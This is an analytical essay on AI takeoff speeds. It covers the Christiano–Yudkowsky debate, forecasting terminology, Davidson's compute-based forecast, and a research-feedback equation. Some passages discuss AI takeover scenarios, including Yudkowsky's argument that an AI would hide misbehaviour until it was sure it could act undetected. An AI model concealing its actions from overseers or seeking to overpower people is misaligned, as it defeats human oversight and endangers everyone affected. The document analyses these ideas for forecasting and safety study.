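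The MIT data also show how much the choice of measure matters. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This rapid growth mostly reflects how little success depends on length. When the curve is nearly flat, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which it crosses 60%. With METR's steeper slope, the same improvement would double the length only about every 11 months. A forecaster could describe the same models on the same tasks using either the 2.7-month doubling time or the gain of eight to ten points a year. The researchers reasonably prefer the second figure.

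Their evidence against crashing waves is strong for the kind of work they tested. But every task had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information, and the models could answer in at most 700 words. The study therefore left out work in which an AI spends hours opening files, running software and building on its own earlier results, which is where the 100-step arithmetic should matter most. The averages could also hide jumps. If AI mastered each task suddenly but at different times, the average over thousands of tasks would still rise steadily.

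AI has done far worse on whole projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the study on 2 April, mentions that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on such projects, and when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of them. If the success rate rose to 40% within a year or so, that would look much more like a wave. It would be hard to say how many years ahead of trend the rise was, because the rate was so recently near zero that there is no earlier pace of improvement to compare it with.

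### Smooth losses and uneven abilities

The smoothest trends in AI are in measures that nobody cares about for their own sake. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its "pretraining loss" measures how badly it does so. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts an argument about perplexity, a closely related measure. Barnett had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity, so they were not the surprise Yudkowsky thought they were. The writer Gwern replied that nobody can tell from a perplexity score what a model will be able to do. Perplexity could fall by one point every year, and the model could be useless after twenty years but extremely powerful after twenty-one.

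In OpenAI's 2026 figures, GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but very different capability scores. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and pretraining loss doesn't measure the benefit of that training. The step from GPT-4o to o3 therefore looks large on a chart of capability but barely shows on a chart of loss.

Yudkowsky compared the gradualists' use of such trends to a shell game, in which someone points to a smooth line beneath abrupt changes in ability and expects the audience to conclude that abilities will change smoothly too. Christiano thought this was unfair. He was willing to predict gradual progress in things Yudkowsky might care about, such as the jobs AI does, what people pay for it or its scores on any existing benchmark, and said that Yudkowsky should propose something else if he disliked all of these. Christiano has the stronger argument here,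 because Gwern's point defeats only an argument that rests on perplexity alone, and Christiano's case doesn't depend on perplexity.

### Do weaker systems come first?

The case against expecting a sudden jump, set out in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), has two premises. First, a slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build it first. Second, a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability. If both are true, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that somewhat weaker AI has already transformed.

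The profit motive makes the first premise more plausible. Christiano argued that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because that AI would have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in September 2021. On the 14th, he and Christiano also met on a Discord server to work out where they disagreed, as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts. Yudkowsky accepted the first premise, but in a sense that made it nearly worthless, because someone can look back after any event, however sudden, and find a precursor. One hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, he noted, there was a reactor that almost sustained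 one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

He rejected the second premise, arguing that some abilities are worth almost nothing until they cross a threshold. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas therefore need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. As a comparison, he asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions.

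A nuclear chain reaction is the clearest example. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and a factor of 0.999, the reaction dies down, and about 45 neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the reaction runs away, and there are about 22 billion neutrons after the same number of generations.

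Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI has a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction. Alexander found the comparison confusing, because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. Discoveries don't disappear if the next one is slow to arrive, so any AI that can keep improving itself is above the threshold in some sense, and what matters is how long each improvement takes. His argument seems right, but it leaves open whether some other ability, such as planning over long periods, has a threshold of its own.

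Christiano replied that if AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, AI will overtake human researchers at about the time it becomes as fast as they are. He saw no reason for the crossover to wait until AI could double its capability in ten seconds. He expects the same of entirely new technologies. In his view, a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in any field that matters, people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up. Progress on both approaches is then continuous, and there is plenty of data before the new one overtakes the old. Transatlantic flight broadly fits this description, since planes had been improving in public for sixteen years, yet the record they broke still jumped by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the previous rate.

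Yudkowsky's main example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the best human Go players. Christiano thought it was a few years ahead of trend at most, and explained the jump by how small the field had been. Individual programmers and small teams had written the earlier Go programs before a large, rich laboratory took up the problem. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time anyone could build transformative AI, leaving no room for a newcomer to make a similar jump.

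One of Christiano's readers objected that how crowded a field is depends on where one draws its boundary. Many people were working on flight in 1903 if balloons and airships count, but rather few if they don't. If a small group builds the decisive AI with some new technique, everyone can say afterward that the technique was an uncrowded field. Christiano answered that such surprises make up a small share of technological progress however one measures it, which fits the AI Impacts figures reasonably well. He also thought people should be able to say in advance why AI would be an exception, as they could have for nuclear weapons. Grace lists some of the reasons nuclear weapons were an exception: a newly discovered source of energy, a sudden enormous investment, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material.

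Even if weaker AI does come first, it might not change the world, and Yudkowsky mentioned two possible reasons. The first is regulation. He said that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time goes to getting it approved, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. The second is concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious, while one that was sure it could hide everything might act at once. The two AIs would be almost equally capable, but outsiders would see a jump from no misbehaviour to a great deal.

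These objections seem stronger to me than the search for missing precursors, because they don't require a break in the technology. Christiano's first premise has held up well so far. In 2021 he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and a large industry has since grown around a long series of gradually improving models. His second premise is about what happens near the very top of the scale, where no one has any evidence yet.

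### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's other main example is the human species. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but nothing like 10% of our effect on the world. Humans evolved from the last common ancestor within a few million years, through a modest number of genetic changes. Their brains had been selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains later enabled them to build nuclear power plants.

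Alexander applies this to the timescale of AI. The seven million years since humans and chimpanzees split are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history, from 1955 to 2022, when he was writing, is roughly one year. If chimpanzee-level AI can't double the world economy and human-level AI follows a year later, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Alexander rightly calls the comparison very forced.

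Christiano had answered the example in 2018. He argued that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it could easily miss simple improvements in those abilities for a very long time. Progress in them was rapid once conditions changed and they began to matter for survival. Evolution gradually improves the traits it is selecting for, while other traits can change abruptly. AI developers will be selecting for usefulness all along, so usefulness should grow without such leaps. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. Its sales jump as soon as it starts one, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything.

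Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the "changing selection pressures argument" in 2020 and criticised it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He split it into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which he thought about 50% likely. The second is that people will keep finding and making all the simple, powerful improvements to their AIs, which he thought 30% likely.

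On the first claim, Ngo considered why no other animal has anything like human culture. He gave 45% to the main reason being that evolution wasn't selecting for it, as Christiano's argument requires. He gave 40% to culture being of little use to animals without other, more basic abilities, and 15% to its being too complex for them to acquire. If culture only becomes useful above some level of general ability, there is a real threshold, and AI might have one too.

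Copying accuracy could create such a threshold. If each animal learns a skill correctly from another 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before one of them gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through twenty, and at 99% through a hundred. The arithmetic is the same as in the 100-step task. A modest improvement in copying could therefore allow a species to start building on what earlier generations knew.

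Ngo had more serious doubts about the second claim. People overlook simple improvements too. Much of the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits. Computing power also keeps getting cheaper, so an idea found late may have a much larger effect than it would have had earlier. And developers shape a modern AI's abilities indirectly, through a training process that rewards certain results. That process may reward something slightly different from what they wanted, much as evolution did.

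A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps* replied that there probably were simple changes, and that the issue was whether people would fail to find them. The argument then depends entirely on Ngo's second claim, where Christiano has an advantage because thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for exactly such improvements.

Ngo moved some way toward Christiano. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (September 2021), he argued that chimpanzees evolved with no accumulated culture to learn from, whereas AIs learn from human culture, including vast amounts of language, from the start, so later systems can't make a sudden gain by beginning to learn from it. This is probably the best reason to expect AI not to repeat the human leap, but it removes only one source of sudden gains. Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano still applies to the rest. Whatever evolution was selecting for,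 a small change to a brain produced an enormous range of new abilities, so such changes exist. We can't infer from the human case how common they are, or whether AI developers will come across one before many smaller improvements have had their effect.

### What the two sides predicted

Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky's theory made few predictions that anyone could check beforehand. He argued that if some future AI could leap from harmless to world-ending, other AI products should occasionally leap from worthless to worth $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky disagreed, replying that regulation could hold back the products without holding back the AI. Alexander says the dispute is hard to settle because Christiano expects steady growth throughout, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until we suddenly die, so the two views predict the same things up to that point. He sides mostly with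 Christiano because, after a long history of gradual change, believing that a huge jump is imminent requires some specific evidence.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their roles suggested. Alexander reported in 2022 that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In a small survey of readers on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7 after the debate. Ngo thought their disagreement was less important than it looked, because even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than anything most people expect. He suggested classing both positions as "fast takeoff" and comparing them with Hanson's view that AI will move the economy onto a steeper exponential curve.

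## When it starts, how long it lasts and how abrupt it is

Ngo put Christiano and Yudkowsky in the same "fast takeoff" camp because he was thinking of how little time the transition to superintelligence would take. The two of them had mostly been arguing about whether that transition would include a sudden jump. Newcomers often think the distinction is about dates and assume that a slow takeoff is one that comes later.

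A takeoff's onset, duration and abruptness are separate properties. The onset is the date at which takeoff begins. The duration is the calendar time between a stated starting milestone and a stated end milestone. The abruptness is the size of the largest single jump, measured against the earlier trend. People give all three in years, which makes them easier to confuse. For example, a takeoff could begin in 2030, last two years and include a jump equal to fifty years of progress on the earlier trend.

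### Four paths with dates

Suppose that takeoff starts when AI first makes AI research clearly faster, and ends when AI surpasses all humans at almost every intellectual task.

In path A, AI starts to speed up research at the beginning of 2027. Each new system improves on the last by about as much as the trend would predict, and AI surpasses all humans at the beginning of 2031. In path B, AI remains a minor tool until the beginning of 2038, when a laboratory finds a missing idea and AI surpasses all humans in eight weeks. In path C, AI both starts to speed up research and surpasses all humans in 2027, but without a jump, because it was already improving so quickly that each month's system is about what people expected from the months before.

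Most participants in the debate would call A slow and B fast, yet A ends seven years earlier. Someone who relaxes about the early 2030s because they hear that takeoff will probably be slow has misunderstood the forecast. Path C is slow if "slow" means gradual, and fast if "fast" means taking little time. Fixed time ranges don't settle which paths are slow, because the ranges themselves differ. By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's ranges, A is slow while B and C are fast, but A (four years), B (eight weeks) and C (one year) all fall within what Bostrom called moderate.

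| Duration and abruptness | Onset in 2027 | Onset in 2038 | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no large jump | Path A: 2027 to 2031 | The same four years, from 2038 to 2042 | Slow |
| Short, no large jump | Path C: all within 2027 | All within 2038 | Slow or fast, depending on the speaker |
| Short, with a large jump | Eight weeks in 2027 | Path B: eight weeks in 2038 | Fast |
| Long, with a few large jumps | Path D: jumps in 2027, 2035 and 2046 | Jumps in 2038, 2046 and 2057 | None |

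People rarely discuss the last row. In path D, a new technique suddenly turns AI from a minor tool into a good research assistant in 2027. Progress then almost stops until a second idea brings another leap in 2035, and a third takes AI past all humans in 2046. This takeoff lasts nineteen years, and nearly all the progress happens in three short bursts. The record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic behaved somewhat like this, with large jumps in 1919 and 1957.

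*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, comes close to describing path D. It treats a jump around human-level AI and an intelligence explosion as separate questions, so one of its four combinations is a jump with no explosion afterward. None of the views it classifies (those of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and a generic sceptic) falls into that combination, but nothing rules it out. The post also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four conceptual breakthroughs that human-level AI would still need. If each brought a large jump and they came a decade apart, the result would look much like path D.

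Even writers who set out to separate duration from abruptness can easily conflate them. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists the speed and the continuity of a takeoff as different factors. Just before that, it presents only two possibilities, that AI's capability and impact will grow gradually over years or explosively over days or weeks, which leaves out C and D.

The difference between how long takeoff lasts and how abrupt it is matters for safety work. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) points out that developers will probably use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This may work in a short but gradual takeoff, because each generation is only a little less capable than its successor. A large jump in capability could leave one generation unable to help with the next, however long the takeoff lasts.

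The choice of milestones can greatly change how long a forecast takeoff lasts. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes a forecast by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them (AGI). He expected superintelligence one to twelve months after that. His takeoff lasts about three to four years if it starts at the 20% milestone, and possibly only a month if it starts at AGI.

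Lowering the bar for AGI moves the onset earlier and lengthens the takeoff by the same amount, even though nothing about the world has changed. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that people with the very shortest timelines are especially likely to be forecasting a mild version of AGI, which exaggerates how long they expect takeoff to last. She also thinks the main disagreement has moved from when AGI will arrive to how long it will then take to transform the world. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even many who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI within ten years, but they think the transformation will take a very long time.

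### The complaint about "slow"

In the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) asked people to stop using the term "slow takeoff". Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time than a fast one. The mistake was easy to make because Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one. Raemon's bigger objection was that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner, because early AI would already be helping to build later AI, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody would seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end.

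Raemon thought the word had already wasted a lot of time on LessWrong and would mislead policymakers who were just starting to pay attention. He offered to bet money that this would have real consequences. One reader objected that the public doesn't much care what a forum calls things. Raemon replied that at least a few influential people read LessWrong, or papers that borrow its vocabulary, and that switching to another word takes almost no effort. That seems right, since even a small benefit would justify so small a change.

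Raemon's complaint about this confusion contains a version of it. Raemon equated the misreading, "takes longer calendar time", with what people now call short versus long timelines. But a takeoff that starts tomorrow can still take a long time. When a commenter said that the important quantity was the time from the first transformatively useful AI to AI far beyond humans, Raemon first suggested that "smooth takeoff/long timelines" already covered it.

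The commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose that training larger models is enough to reach superintelligence, but that this takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, while the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33. If developers begin at 10^27 and use 3.3 times as much computation every year, they reach transformative AI after a little over twelve years and superintelligence a year later. The takeoff starts late and is short, but progress never jumps. The commenter added that someone in 2000 who predicted a smooth, short takeoff ending before 2029 would have been describing this combination, with timelines that were long by the standards of 2000.

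Other readers defended the old words. One looked at a graph of different takeoffs and thought the less steep curve was obviously the slower one, whichever date it ended on. If one person starts driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday and another flies there on Friday, the flight is faster even if the driver arrives first. By this standard, "slow" fits path A, because A takes four years and B takes eight weeks.

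The answer was that the meaning of "fast" depends on what people have just asked. If a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, and you say that the fastest flight gets in at five and the slowest at two, you will confuse them. Conversations about AI usually begin with how soon it will come, so listeners take "fast" to mean "soon". The defender replied that takeoff is more like getting an ice cream cake to a party, where the length of the trip matters more than the arrival time because the cake melts on the way. But the defender accepted that people who have been discussing dates could easily misunderstand, and came to think the terminology was bad.

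The defence also works only for people who use "slow" to describe duration. Christiano's definition doesn't mention duration, and many others use the word to mean that there will be no jump. They would call Path C slow even though its curve is very steep.

### Does a gradual takeoff come sooner?

The idea that gradual progress brings AGI sooner goes back to Christiano's 2018 essay, in which he wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, and sooner. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* (2022) gives the full argument. If takeoff is gradual, AI becomes useful well before AGI. It does some of the AI research, its profits attract money, computers and talented people, and it frees workers from other jobs to work on AI. If takeoff is sudden, AI is of little use until it crosses some threshold, so people have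 to reach that threshold without its help.

Paths A and B illustrate this. Suppose that at the beginning of 2027 the remaining research would take people eleven years without AI. In path B they get no help from AI and reach the threshold at the beginning of 2038. In path A, AI makes research 1.5 times as fast in 2027, twice as fast in 2028, three times as fast in 2029 and 4.5 times as fast in 2030. Those four years contain 1.5 + 2 + 3 + 4.5 = 11 years' worth of research, so they reach the threshold at the beginning of 2031. The problem is equally hard in both paths, and AI's help accounts for the whole seven-year difference.

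In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson used a much more detailed model and reached a similar conclusion, that counting the work of systems short of AGI makes timelines shorter. An earlier Open Philanthropy model that did not count this work originally gave a date of about 2052 for human-level AI, and Davidson's gave 2043. Both estimates are old, but the gap suggests that counting this work could shorten timelines by years.

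Alexander said that a slow takeoff will "necessarily be faster" than a fast one, because its curve is higher at every point on his graph. In a footnote, he asked whether this was just an artifact of where he had drawn the cliff that represents the sudden leap. He answered that wherever the cliff is, people will reach it sooner if AI has been helping them along the way. This is a good argument that early usefulness brings the date forward, but a world can have early help from AI and still have a cliff at the end. The absence of jumps affects the date only because it tends to go with early usefulness.

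In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky called Christiano's way of putting it disingenuous, because people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021. They expected those effects "earlier" only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and their estimate of that date depends on what they believe about how intelligence scales. On the graph Yudkowsky considered correct, the slow-takeoff curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, climbs gently and reaches the top later.

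Christiano compared two ways of solving a problem of fixed difficulty, as in the example with eleven years of research, whereas Yudkowsky compared the beliefs of two groups of people who also disagreed about how difficult the problem was. Yudkowsky was right about the groups at the time, and his graph is a fair picture of their forecasts, but it does not refute Christiano's claim about a problem of fixed difficulty.

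The 2022 post at first made the claim without this condition. Its title was "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", and the text said that this held "all else being equal". A commenter objected that nobody can say what "all else" includes. Worlds with a gradual takeoff differ in many ways from worlds with a sudden one, and one could hold fixed total research effort, human research effort or how people decide where to put their resources.

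In the example, the date path A ends depends on what is held constant. If human effort stays the same and AI's work is added to it, path A ends in 2031. If total effort stays the same, because companies replace researchers with AI and keep the savings, path A takes eleven years and ends in 2038, the same year as path B. If investors keep funding whatever earns money, early AI products attract more funding and path A ends before 2031. The author accepted the objection and changed the title, but "AGI difficulty" removes only part of the ambiguity, because it leaves open who does the work and how much they spend. Another reader noted that if research in the sudden world already has as much money as it can use, extra money from early products won't speed up research.

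A third commenter showed that the result can reverse. Suppose both worlds would reach AGI in ten years if AI gave no help. Useful early systems might cut this to five years in the gradual world, while the sudden world still takes ten. Now suppose instead that both worlds would take ten years to reach an AI half as advanced as AGI. The sudden world then jumps straight to AGI. The gradual world would need another five years without AI's help. That help might cut its total from fifteen years to twelve and a half, but it would still get there later. The jump saves more time than AI's help does because it skips the second half of the problem. Yudkowsky's graph makes sense on this second assumption, since he thinks a few insights might carry AI most of the way.

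Another commenter, Stefan Schubert, gave a more extreme example, in which a sudden takeoff produces AGI tomorrow and no gradual takeoff could arrive as soon. Someone replied that the two scenarios involve different difficulties, since in the first we already know enough to build AGI and in the second we don't. This reply saves the claim but removes most of its use for forecasting, because nobody knows how difficult AGI is, and anyone who learns that takeoff will be gradual should also change their mind about the difficulty. The 2022 post acknowledges this, saying that people who expect a gradual takeoff and long timelines probably think each improvement in AI is hard to make, while people who expect a sudden takeoff soon probably think the threshold for explosive growth is low.

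So the claim is sound as a statement about AI's help with research, but learning that takeoff will be gradual is not a reason to forecast AGI sooner. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for the first milestone. A forecaster's association with slow takeoff is also a poor guide to when they expect AI to arrive. Christiano popularised the term "slow takeoff", but according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 he was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months.

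The onset of takeoff may also affect its duration. The 2023 post on short timelines argues that an early start makes for a longer and smoother takeoff, partly because it leaves less "compute overhang", meaning computing power that exists but that nobody is yet using for AI. If the decisive software comes late, when cheap chips are plentiful, developers can run it at enormous scale immediately. If it comes early, they have to wait while factories make more chips. This is one reason Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has favoured short timelines combined with a slow takeoff. The argument depends on how much idle hardware there is at each date, which is a fact about the chip industry and doesn't follow from the meaning of either term.

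### What to say instead

Raemon had proposed "smooth" and "sharp" years before the 2024 post, but had also come to like "hard" and "soft", which are older and less likely to be misheard as "short". Raemon left an earlier draft of the complaint unpublished for three years, unable to choose between the two pairs. This time Raemon published without choosing and polled readers, who added more candidates.

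| Terms | What they describe | What they leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth / sharp | Abruptness | How long takeoff lasts |
| Gradual / sudden | Abruptness | How long it lasts, though "gradual" suggests years |
| Continuous / discontinuous | Abruptness | Which earlier trend is the standard |
| Hard / soft | Duration, abruptness and location together | Which of these the speaker means |
| Short / long | Duration | The start and end points, and whether there are jumps |
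| "Months-long", "years-long" | Duration, with a unit | The start and end points, and whether there are jumps |
| Soon / late | Onset | Everything after the onset |

Each pair describes at most one property clearly. "Smooth" and "sharp" are the plainest words for abruptness, but one commenter thought that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all sound slow, as if ordinary people would have time to understand what was happening and stay in control. Path C is smooth but would give them only a few months.

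"Continuous" has a mathematical meaning that doesn't help here, as the previous section explained, and Raemon thought the word had too many syllables to catch on. Whether growth looks continuous also depends on the timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* observes that world output over the past ten thousand years fits a single accelerating curve, so its growth could be called continuous. On a scale of millennia, though, the Industrial Revolution seems sudden. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* mentions that some people preferred "gradual" or "incremental", partly for this reason.

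The 2022 post recommends "gradual" and "sudden", but new words don't help much if they keep the old definitions. The post defines "gradual" by Christiano's test of economic doublings, under which a technology that advances at a perfectly steady rate can count as sudden. It also offers a version in which AI capabilities, rather than world output, must double over four years before they first double in one. Capability has no agreed unit, so it isn't clear what doubling it would mean. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* lists slow, soft and gradual takeoff as other names for the same group of views, and notes that these views differ in the details.

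"Short" and "long" describe how long a takeoff lasts, but they sound too much like short and long timelines. Raemon wondered whether the real trouble was that the words "takeoff" and "timelines" are so similar. Some readers proposed "internal" and "external", or "isolated" and "integrated", to distinguish an AI that improves itself in isolation from progress spread across the economy. Hanson raised that question in 2008, and it is worth asking, but it is separate from when a takeoff starts, how long it lasts and how abrupt it is.

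The most useful suggestion was to drop the word pairs. One commenter complained that a choice between two words holds far too little information, since "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. This commenter preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them. The example was the time from when senior government officials grasp what is coming to when a set of AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to, because governments would have to act in that period. Another reader suggested adding the unit, as in "months-long takeoff", which is shorter but leaves out the milestones. Neither suggestion covers jumps, so these must be described separately. For example, Path A is a four-year takeoff, from 2027 to 2031, with no large jump.

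Some recent forecasts already take roughly this form. *AI Takeoff: Complex Tasks and Pacing* (November 2026) predicts that AI will outperform the top experts by February 2029, or by June 2027 if its judgment about hard-to-measure research goals improves as quickly as its judgment about easily measured ones. Readers can see which assumption moves the date by twenty months, and can later check the forecast without agreeing on whether to call the takeoff slow.

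## How progress can be gradual and fast at the same time

In path C from the previous section, AI passes all humans within 2027, although no system is far ahead of the one before it. Tom Davidson argued in a short 2023 essay that we should expect something like this. He was answering Scott Alexander, who had taken comfort from how each GPT model improved on the last by a fairly predictable amount. Alexander suggested imagining AI at the level of a human genius in the 2030s and AI that could destroy the world in the 2040s. Davidson agreed that progress had been continuous and didn't expect that to change. But he thought that once AI could do research as well as a human expert, it would be less than a year before AI could easily overpower humanity.

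### Millions of copies

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough chips to run a great many copies. Davidson worked out how many for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Outside estimates put its training at about 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. If that took four months, OpenAI's chips were performing about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. A model of that size needs about 10^12 operations to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word, so the same chips could produce three million tokens a second. That is enough for 300,000 tasks at once, at ten tokens a second each. (The chips couldn't hold 300,000 copies in memory, but a single copy can work on many tasks at a time.)

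The number of copies grows as models get bigger. Developers usually increased a model's size and its training data together, so a model ten times as large took 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. The chips that trained it could therefore run ten times as many copies. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each be ten times as large as the model before, which gives three million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

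He then supposed that GPT-6 would be as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, in the sense that each token was worth a tenth of a second of that person's thought. If OpenAI had 300 human researchers, it would suddenly have the equivalent of 30 million, or 100,000 times as many. The AI researchers would work through the night, and OpenAI could also run fewer of them at a higher speed.

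These figures date from early 2023, when GPT-5 and GPT-6 were hypothetical. OpenAI has since released models under both names and still employs human researchers. Many models now think at length before they answer, which reduces the number of useful copies. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote and the research group Forethought published, considers an AI that needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects better software to close this gap soon. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold gap would take five years to close, or less if AI had already sped up research.

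The argument holds even if the factor is smaller than 100,000, as long as AI adds far more research work than people were doing before. That work produces better AI, which does more research, so each improvement comes sooner than the last. Davidson did not expect the workforce to jump overnight, because less capable AI would already have been speeding up research. He also pointed out that laboratories could choose not to use their AI in this way, though he thought they would be tempted to use it.

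### Three years from 20% to 100%

The essay drew on a much larger model, which also produced Davidson's forecast that going from 20% of jobs to all of them would take about three years. A summary in the LessWrong discussion *the ai explosion might never happen* gives a median of 2.9 years and an 80% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

"20% of jobs" is shorthand for 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by how much people earned from doing them in 2020. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson defines cognitive tasks as any work that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include diagnosing the leak and deciding what to do next, but not turning the wrench. AI can "readily" automate a task if the necessary changes would be profitable, organisations could make them within a year, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. The three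 years therefore refer to growth in what AI could take over. Davidson treats AI's actual effect on the world as a separate kind of takeoff, which may be faster or slower.

One of Davidson's examples shows why he expected the last part to go so quickly. Suppose 20,000 good researchers work on AI software and its efficiency doubles every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easy ideas will be gone, so suppose a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years. If the developer uses a tenth of its training chips to run AI researchers, it might have 100 million of these, which would do that work in about two weeks. Allowing a margin, Davidson wrote that the first doubling would take about a month.

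Alexander, who had previously called this kind of takeoff slow, accepted the correction. He compared such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest. The mountainside is continuous, since every point is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away, but it is still dangerously steep.

He also tried the online version of the model, where most changes to the settings moved the date of the explosion without preventing it. He could prevent it by assuming that extra researchers hardly help, or that a few tasks that AI can't do hold up all the others. The model's own "conservative" settings also prevented it, even after he put those two assumptions back to normal. Whether the model produces an explosion therefore depends on a few quantities that a much simpler equation can isolate.

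### The feedback equation

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the equation from a standard economic model of research. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research work. The model is

dS/dt = δ L^λ S^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, and λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the harder each improvement makes the next.

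When people do the research, L depends on how many people there are. When AI does it, L depends on the number of chips, C, and on how efficiently the software uses them, so L = C × S. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the model and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt)/S = δ C^λ S^(λ−β)

With the number of chips fixed, everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, the growth rate rises as software improves, and every doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is larger, every doubling takes longer. If they are equal, software grows exponentially at a steady rate. Another way to state the condition is that growth accelerates when r = λ/β is greater than 1. This r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for a different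 quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.)

Good's argument lacked this estimate. It also shows that the size of the AI workforce and the strength of the feedback are separate. If λ were only 0.2, 100,000 times as many researchers would make research just ten times as fast, because 100,000^0.2 is 10. After that initial boost, research would speed up or slow down depending on β.

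Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The following table shows two cases, one where each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before and one where each takes 125% as long.

| Doubling | Time it takes (80%) | Finished after | Time it takes (125%) | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 1 year | 12 months | 1 year |
| 2nd | 9.6 months | 1.8 years | 15 months | 2.3 years |
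| 5th | 4.9 months | 3.4 years | 29 months | 8.2 years |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 4.5 years | 89 months | 33 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. On the accelerating path this takes about 54 months, and the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks. On the other path it takes about 33 years. The paths differ only in how long each doubling takes relative to the one before. If λ is 1, an r of about 1.5 produces the accelerating path and an r of about 0.76 produces the other.

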